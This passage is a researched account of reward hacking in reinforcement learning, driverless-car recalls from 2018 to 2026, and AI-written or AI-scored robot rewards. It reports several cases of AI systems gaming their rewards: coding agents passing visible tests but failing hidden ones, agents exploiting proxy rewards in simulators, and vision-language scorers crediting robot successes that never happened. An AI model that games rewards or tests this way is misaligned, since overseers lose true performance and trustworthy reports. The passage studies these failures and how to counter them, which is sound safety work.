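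This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, so it allows positive results. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable in this sense.

Average speed qualifies as a proxy for traffic flow because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation fails only when cars stop indefinitely on ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in the ramp case, but they measured it over runs of their trained agents, not over human driving.

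Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward. Let *G* be the gain in true reward over the base policy and *P* the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It is zero if they match, and it grows quickly if the new policy spends a lot of time in situations that were rare under the base policy. If cars under the base policy spend 1% of their time stopped on a ramp and the new policy raises this to 20%, χ² is about 3.6. The bound does not apply to a policy that does something the base policy never does.

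Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward must rise by at least 0.18 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.13, so the true reward may have fallen. The training method therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ², and the penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

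Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, which keeps each action's probability close to the base policy's. This may not be enough for a machine that acts many times in succession. An insulin pump that gives slightly too little at each dose stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy accounts for the states those small changes lead to.

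The table gives the true reward in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used. Rewards closer to zero are better. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the true and proxy rewards in the insulin task, making patient health the true reward and cost the proxy.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
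| Proxy, staying close in actions | −1,330 | −12.2 | −73,400 |
| Proxy, staying close in occupancy | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 |
| True reward (normally impossible) | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three environments. Policies trained with the occupancy penalty avoided this and achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control. In the pandemic environment they achieved only about 11%, probably because a good policy there has to behave very differently from the base policy. Any penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour makes such a policy hard to find.

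These results also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice. The researchers trained policies with several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which designers in the field could not observe. A penalty also needs a trustworthy base policy, which human driving provides for traffic but which may not exist for a new kind of machine.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

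Many reward functions have the same correlation with a proxy, so the correlation alone does not identify the true reward. A policy may do well under one of these functions and terribly under another. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions was worst for them. The robot in inverse reward design similarly chose the route with the best worst-case reward.

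There are infinitely many such rewards, but Liu and colleagues found a formula for the worst one, so the agent does not have to search for it. In the same notation as before, they guarantee that

$$G \;\ge\; rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

The *P*² under the square root accounts for the part of the change in behaviour that raises the proxy. In the earlier example, with *r* at 0.8, *P* at 0.5 and χ² at 0.36, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.18 to 0.20. The method also trains its occupancy-estimating network more thoroughly. In the older method, an undertrained network had let agents visit situations that the base policy never reached.

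The table compares the two methods. Scores are in standard deviations of reward under the base policy, and a worst-case score of zero would mean performing the same as that policy.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, base policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79,700 |
| True reward, occupancy penalty | −666 | −12.8 | −49,700 |
| True reward, robust method | −750 | −11.0 | −48,200 |
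| Worst case, occupancy penalty | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 |
| Worst case, robust method | −268 | −63 | −1.7 |

The robust method greatly improved the worst-case scores. Its true reward was slightly higher than the older method's in two tasks and lower in traffic, as one might expect from a method designed to handle rewards other than the real one. Every worst-case score was still below zero, so a correlation with the proxy was not enough to prove that any of these policies was better than the base policy. The scores also exclude runs that reached situations the base policy never visited.

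Some of those worst-case rewards are formulas that no designer would want. A variant of the method considers only more realistic rewards, which are weighted sums of known features such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Its worst-case scores were 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, both better than the base policy. But this guarantee held only if the designers had listed the right features. When the researchers used the features of the true reward, which include commuting time and political cost, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

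The designer must also choose *r*, and a bad choice can do harm. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 led to a higher true reward than the base policy. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 did. They picked the value with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true reward, and got good results in all three tasks. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose *r*. Designers who can measure the true reward in a sample of situations could estimate the correlation directly.

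### Do abler optimisers do more harm?

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, five of nine proxy rewards led to lower true reward as networks grew, but greater ability improved the outcome in the Riverraid task with the shooting penalty. These results support a narrower claim than their prediction that reward hacking would become more pronounced as developers trained larger models, unless someone found countermeasures. In the random tasks of Karwowski and colleagues, heavier optimisation eventually lowered the true reward about a fifth of the time.

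Some later tests on language models found instead that stronger or larger models hack their rewards less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the finished programs. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores, which measures reward hacking, was smaller for them, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two rewards. In the safety gridworlds, by contrast, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports that the behaviour persisted when model size was increased to 14 billion parameters.

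Greater ability helps an agent find flaws in its reward, but it may also help the agent work out what people meant, which would reconcile these findings. The traffic agent could only find flaws, because nothing in its training referred to commuting time. A coding agent has a specification to read, and a better program passes both sets of tests. Most controllers and robots trained by reinforcement learning from a numerical reward alone are more like the traffic agent. A robot that takes instructions through a language model may fall between the two. A lower rate of hacking doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a more capable machine could do more damage when it does exploit its reward.

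None of these experiments involved a real car or patient. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the glucose simulator, and the traffic simulator uses a widely accepted model of human driving, so the tasks are more realistic than a grid world. But the agents trained without the speed limiters, alarms and human operators that most real machines have, and the researchers chose proxy rewards to study how they fail. The results are good evidence that a reward that is tolerable with a weak optimiser can cause harm with a stronger one, sometimes without warning, but they don't show how often this happens on roads or in hospitals.

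## Crashes and recalls of driverless cars, 2018–2026

The simulated cars blocked a slip road because their reward favoured it. The cause is harder to find when a real driverless car misbehaves, because its software mixes learned models with written rules and companies publish little about either. Most of the evidence comes through two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and names a probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects, and a company that recalls its cars must send it a report on the fault. A recall of driverless cars is often just a software update. Companies write the recall reports, so the reports are better evidence of what a company changed than of everything that went wrong.

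In many of these cases, a car broke a traffic rule without hurting anyone, so the perfect-sensing test has to apply to the unwanted behaviour instead of the harm.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

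The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph, which left ample time to stop. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and it never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier movements, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

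The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

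By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, it would still have hit her, but at between 17 and 27 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes responded.

Perfect sensing and prediction would almost certainly have saved Herzberg, because the car would have started braking several seconds earlier. In that sense, the main technical failure was in sensing and prediction rather than in the objective. But the requirements also failed to provide for jaywalkers, an error much like the assumption about touchdown at Warsaw. The rule for unavoidable collisions was wrong too. It treated braking as worthless unless it prevented the collision, although a slower impact is much less likely to kill. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. In Uber's simulation, the revised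 car began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of the people in its test cars. Uber had relied on a human to cover the one-second delay without making sure they were paying attention.

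### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, causing serious injuries.

Cruise's cars were supposed to stay where they were after some collisions but leave the traffic lane after others, since a stationary car can cause another crash. The software misclassified this collision as an impact on the taxi's side, which called for pulling over. According to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned, one of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. The taxi made its final stop only when it detected that one of its wheels was turning at an abnormal speed.

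The dragging was mainly a sensing failure, because the taxi would have stayed still if it had detected the person underneath it. Under Cruise's rule, losing track of her removed the reason to stop. A more cautious rule could have prevented the dragging despite the sensing failure, by requiring the taxi to stay still after hitting a person until it had located that person.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they responded to collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would probably not reveal a fault this rare.

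### Tesla's rolling stops, 2022

Tesla's case is simpler because its engineers chose the behaviour. From October 2020, some cars running a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software could roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph, although US law requires a full stop. The software allowed this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, if visibility was good enough, and if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

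The written rule caused the unwanted behaviour, since even a car with perfect sensing would have rolled past the stop sign. Such a car would have hit no one, however, because it would have reliably detected that nobody was there. The harm the law is meant to prevent therefore requires a second fault, such as failing to detect a cyclist. A full stop gives a driver more time to notice the cyclist, and the rule removed some of that protection to save a few seconds.

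This is a borderline example of misspecification because the cars behaved as Tesla's engineers intended. It qualifies only because the intended objective includes the wishes of other people the car affects, and those wishes were expressed in a law requiring cars to stop.

### A car that moved out of a school bus's way

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Drivers behind the bus must stop and wait, as must oncoming drivers on most undivided roads. In September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began stopping for these buses but driving on too early.

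NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta that prompted a federal investigation. A Waymo taxi approached the right side of a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, passing close to children getting off, and continued down the left side past the extended stop arm.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. Its software had a feature to keep the taxis from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a taxi was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the taxi as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It would then move the taxi to clear the path, even though the school bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

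Waymo had introduced the feature earlier, apparently without this result. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Waymo said the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a taxi as holding up a priority vehicle, which triggered the feature.

The remedy stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. A ranked list of driving rules can contain this kind of error. Both rules were sensible, but their order was wrong when they conflicted.

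Perfect prediction would have prevented many of these incidents, because a taxi does not hold up a bus that is still loading children. But it would not have corrected the order of the rules. Suppose a taxi is blocking a bus whose driver is ready to leave, but the last child is still crossing the road. With perfect prediction and the old priorities, the software would correctly identify the taxi as blocking the bus and would move it while the child was crossing. The older prediction software seems to have hidden this fault, just as a weak optimiser can hide a badly written cost function. An engineer who checked only the new prediction method might easily have missed the fault, because it lay in how another part of the software used the predictions.

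Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September and identified the cause in October, while investigating an increase in such events. It updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related citations, for events between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on 2 December to issue a recall.

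### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 illegal school bus passes by the time NHTSA wrote to Waymo about them. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo believed its recent updates were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

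The district lent Waymo seven school buses of different makes for a four-hour test in a car park, but recorded another two or three violations afterwards. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count starts before the August release, so some of its cases may have had another cause.

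One later incident involved a remote assistant's error. The NTSB began investigating the Austin cases in January, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

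The taxi asked because its sensing was imperfect, so the incident doesn't show that Waymo had failed to correct the order of its rules. It does raise a question about how much authority a remote answer should have. Because a wrong "no" sends a car past children and a wrong "yes" only causes a short wait, it would be reasonable to require a second check before the car moves, as Boeing eventually did when it made MCAS compare two sensors. A month earlier, in the first question of *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked, among other things, for the criteria that either the software or a remote assistant used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus.

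On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo finished the update in November 2025.

Those later incidents show that the update didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If NHTSA had counted 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. NHTSA has kept its total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

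Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That suggests citations continued for some months after the update. The absence of citations since March is also weaker evidence than a count of violations, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record and report the event. The NTSB was still investigating in November and had not announced a probable cause.

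### Flood water and closed freeway lanes

Several other Waymo recalls concerned how a car should respond to a hazard it may or may not have recognised. The flood recall of May 2026 is the most informative because the car had noticed the danger. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. This happened in San Antonio, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), and nobody was hurt.

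The car's response to uncertainty about the water's depth seems to have been wrong, perhaps because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. If its rule was to slow down for possible deep water on fast roads, more sensitive flood detection would not have made it stop. A perfect depth sensor might have, if the software had a separate rule to stop for water that was certainly too deep. Depth is seldom that certain in practice, so a car's rules need to cover doubtful cases.

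Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent fix, used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy did not change how the vehicles responded to flooded roads. Restricting where a machine operates is useful when nobody yet knows how to correct its objective, as long as the operator can predict where the danger will arise.

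The next recall, in June, involved two kinds of fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six taxis in Phoenix failed in April to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. In May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" to failing to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation would be a fault in the objective and the second a fault in sensing. The report doesn't include a count for each cause.

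Waymo's update for 3,871 vehicles addressed both problems by improving recognition, giving construction zones more priority, and making the taxis slow down if they detected that they might be in one. The taxis began to return to freeways on 25 June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more taxis entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, days after California barred its taxis from the state's freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers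 both sensing and response.

On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall over junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Its taxis had failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. A car might move off because it misread the officer's gesture or because it gave a green light priority over the officer, and the two faults would need different repairs.

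Some of Waymo's earlier recalls followed collisions with gates and chains, a telephone pole and a towed vehicle. The software wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The collision with the pole looks more like the result of a fault in a cost function. A taxi hit the pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, and Waymo said its software had given the pole too low a "damage score". A planner that detects an obstacle but underestimates the damage from hitting it may steer into it to avoid something else. Waymo corrected the score and added the hard edge of the road to its map.

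*Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) treats the series of recalls as evidence that Waymo discovers what it overlooked only after incidents on the road. Waymo sees it as a sign that its safety process works. Both can be right, since under the car-safety standard ISO 21448 some faults in specifications are expected to emerge only once cars are in use.

### A child behind a parked car

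On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether a Waymo taxi that struck a child near a school had driven cautiously enough, given the time, the place and the children nearby. The agency planned to examine how Waymo intends its taxis to behave near schools, including their speed. It is not yet clear whether a misspecified objective caused the crash.

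Waymo said that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver, by the company's own model, would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison addresses how quickly the taxi reacted, but not whether it should have been travelling at 17 mph.

By a rough estimate, a taxi that started braking at the same point and with the same force, but at just under 16 mph instead of 17, would have stopped before reaching the child. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, the square of about 15.9. The child's own movement would also have affected the outcome.

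The perfect-sensing test is ambiguous in this case. A sensor that could see through an SUV would have prevented the collision, but no camera or laser scanner can do that. The test is more useful if "perfect sensing" means that the car knows everything it could possibly detect, and knows that it can't see behind the SUV. The car's choice of speed then depends on how its objective weighs a slower trip against the risk of a hidden child.

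### How many of these cases were objective failures?

The table applies the test to all the cases with enough evidence to judge. The last column includes faults in rules and requirements.

| Case | Result | With perfect sensing and prediction | Possible fault in the objective or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | Almost certainly avoided | No provision for jaywalkers; delayed braking |
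| Tesla, rolling stops, 2020–2022 | No known crashes | Car still rolls past the sign | Rule deliberately allowed it |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Serious injury from dragging | Dragging avoided | Car could move without locating the person it hit |
| Waymo, telephone pole, 2024 | Low-speed collision | Unclear | Damage score too low |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | 12 citations, no collisions | Often avoided, but not if the car really blocks the bus | Two rules in the wrong order |
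| Waymo, Austin bus, January 2026 | Illegal pass, no collision | Avoided | Car relied on one remote answer |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Minor injuries | Depends on the chosen speed | Under investigation |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Six entries into construction zones | Avoided | None reported |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Empty car entered flood water | Unclear | Slowed for possible deep water instead of stopping |
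| Waymo, Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Seven entries into closed lanes | Unclear | Other hazards may have had too much priority |

The death and the most serious injury both involved failures of sensing or prediction. The clearest faults in rules, at Tesla and in Waymo's handling of school buses, caused no known injuries. On this evidence, a badly chosen objective has not been the main cause of serious harm from driverless cars. In both the Uber and Cruise cases, however, a better rule could have reduced the harm after the sensing failed.

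None of these official accounts describes a reward like those in published research that scored a crash above staying parked. Waymo's bus incidents are closer to the aircraft accidents at Warsaw and on the 737 MAX, where engineers wrote reasonable rules that failed in combinations they had not considered. The absence of such rewards from the accounts may partly reflect what companies disclose. A recall report contains a few sentences on the cause and no cost function, so a wrong weight in a planner could appear only as "inappropriately prioritizing" one hazard over another.

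The sample is also small, and Waymo accounts for seven of the ten rows, largely because it runs a large driverless fleet and files recalls even for faults that have injured nobody. A company that drove less or disclosed less would have fewer rows even if its cars were no safer.

### What crash rates can show

Waymo's overall crash record is good, at least by calculations that its own staff made or took part in. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. A 2025 analysis by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year, and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected from human drivers in the same cities. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer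 Swiss Re found 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

These comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injured fewer people on the city streets where they drove. They are weaker evidence about freeways, where its taxis later entered closed lanes, and provide little evidence about deaths. NHTSA puts the US average at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, fewer than one death would be expected over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be consistent with average human driving.

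Crash rates also can't show whether the rule for school buses was safe, because nobody crashed. According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, so 12 citations in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November work out to about one per 1.5 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus, so violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a more useful figure. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its vehicles had.

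The lack of collisions is reassuring but limited evidence. If the 12 cited events were a random sample, having no collisions among them would be compatible with a collision rate of up to about 22% per illegal pass. The true rate is probably far lower, because the taxis could still detect and avoid children while passing. A human driver who misunderstands the school bus rule endangers the children on one route, whereas Waymo's August release put the same mistake into about 3,000 taxis. The correction reached all of them within two weeks.

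## Robot rewards written or scored by AI models, 2023–2026

Waymo's engineers corrected their taxis by rewriting rules and priorities themselves, but robotics researchers have begun to give parts of that job to AI models. Writing a good reward formula takes a lot of trial and error. A language model can write the formula, but the formula still needs measurements that a real robot often lacks, such as how far a drawer is open. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can score a video of the robot instead.

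### Language models that write reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and part of the simulator's source code, which lists the quantities a reward can use. It writes 16 reward functions in Python. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and a separate task metric, such as whether a pair of robot hands completed a handover, scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each of the function's terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds.

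Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, even though the researchers kept learning settings that suited the human rewards. Without the record of individual reward terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that did better than the human rewards correlated negatively with them. A reviewer therefore can't judge such a reward by how closely it resembles an expert's.

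This process automates the trial-and-error tuning that most designers already use, but people still have to supply the task metric, and nothing in the search protects what the metric leaves out. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that a metric may not match what people want, and tried replacing it with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. When 20 people compared videos, a large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily.

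### From the simulator to a real robot

A year later, much of the same team applied the method to physical robots in *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024). They explain that a simulated robot can often raise its score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring rewards tends to drop terms that protect the machine, such as a penalty on torque. An engineer could add the penalty afterwards, but too large a weight makes the robot too cautious. The researchers instead instructed GPT-4 to include terms for stability and smoothness, so that it would balance them against the rest of the reward from the start.

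The policies were tested on a four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 m/s along a five-metre track. Some had been trained in simulation with fixed physics, and others with randomised physics, in which friction, motor strength and similar properties vary so that the policy learns to cope with differences between the simulator and the real world.

| Reward | Simulated physics | Average speed of the real robot |
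|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | Fixed | 0 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Fixed | 1.21 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Varied within ranges chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 m/s |
| Written by people | Varied within ranges chosen by people | 1.32 m/s |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, and the robot walked only with the reward written under safety instructions. But the test used just one such reward, so it doesn't show how reliably those instructions work. The comparison with the human-written reward is also inexact, because the policy that used it had trained for a range of speeds, not just 2 m/s.

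In another test, Ma and colleagues kept the safer reward but had GPT-4 choose the physics ranges without telling it which values a policy could handle. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-out that protects the motors. The same reward had produced a steady walk under better physics settings, but an investigator who saw only the jerky robot might easily have blamed the reward.

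### Models that score a robot from video

Reward code like Eureka's works in a simulator because the simulator tracks every object's position. On a real robot, someone usually has to watch each attempt and record whether it succeeded. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score attempts instead. The models take a video and an instruction and return a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

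Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure. They cut some videos short and paired others with instructions that the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The team then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

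The researchers also used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm, and ran each resulting policy 20 times per task.

| Source of reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate scorer produced the better robot, as in simulation, where accuracy and final success had a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues concluded that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness.

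Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a similar scorer on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. In a successful demonstration, a frame three-quarters of the way through counts as 75% progress. Failed attempts have no such scale, so the model also learns from pairs of videos, by predicting which one carries out the instruction better. A pair may contain a success and a failure, a video and its reversed copy, or a video of the right task and one of a different task. In the team's own experiments, robots trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

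### Scores without success

A robot that starts with random movements is a harder test for a scorer than one that has partly learned its task, because it reaches situations that no demonstration contains. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots this way on 40 tasks, with the scorer as the only source of reward. With their own scorer, which writes out its reasoning about what has changed before it estimates progress, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. They reached that rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the scorer and on five with Gemini 3 Pro.

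The researchers compared each scorer's progress scores with the robot's true success. When GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed as scorers, it was mainly through reward hacking, where they gave high progress scores while true success stayed near zero. They scored a gripper near an object as if it had grasped it, or a hidden object as if it had been lifted, and the robots learned to produce such views. SOLE-R1's failures more often combined low scores with low success, so the robot learned little. The researchers also reviewed 100 runs by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause.

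| Main error in failed runs | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The percentages are rough because the 100 runs covered several scorers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so later models may do better. SOLE-R1's advantage may come partly from its training data, which included realistic failures that the researchers made by inserting random actions into good demonstrations. In another experiment, they kept only successes and reversed clips, and reward hacking increased substantially.

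A scorer's mistake is harder to notice when the robot is improving than when it earns high scores but never completes the task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. The researchers counted a run as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot did not complete its task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. The policy, which had already learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

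The researchers then trained copies of this policy with different rewards, for 5,040 practice runs each. One reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the end of the run. Another was the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
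| Robometer, with the reward recipe its developers published | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer increased both outcomes. With the completion signal, the increase in wrong openings was small enough to be due to chance. The training was otherwise the same, so the scorer must have caused the difference.

The researchers also tested the policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, running 120 trials for each kind of policy. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials with the policies from before training, 24.2% with those trained using Robometer and 10.0% with those trained using the completion signal. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a wide margin of error of about 4 to 25 points. Still, each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9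 to 11 times in 40 trials, while none of the three completion-signal policies did so more than 5 times.

### Why the usual checks passed

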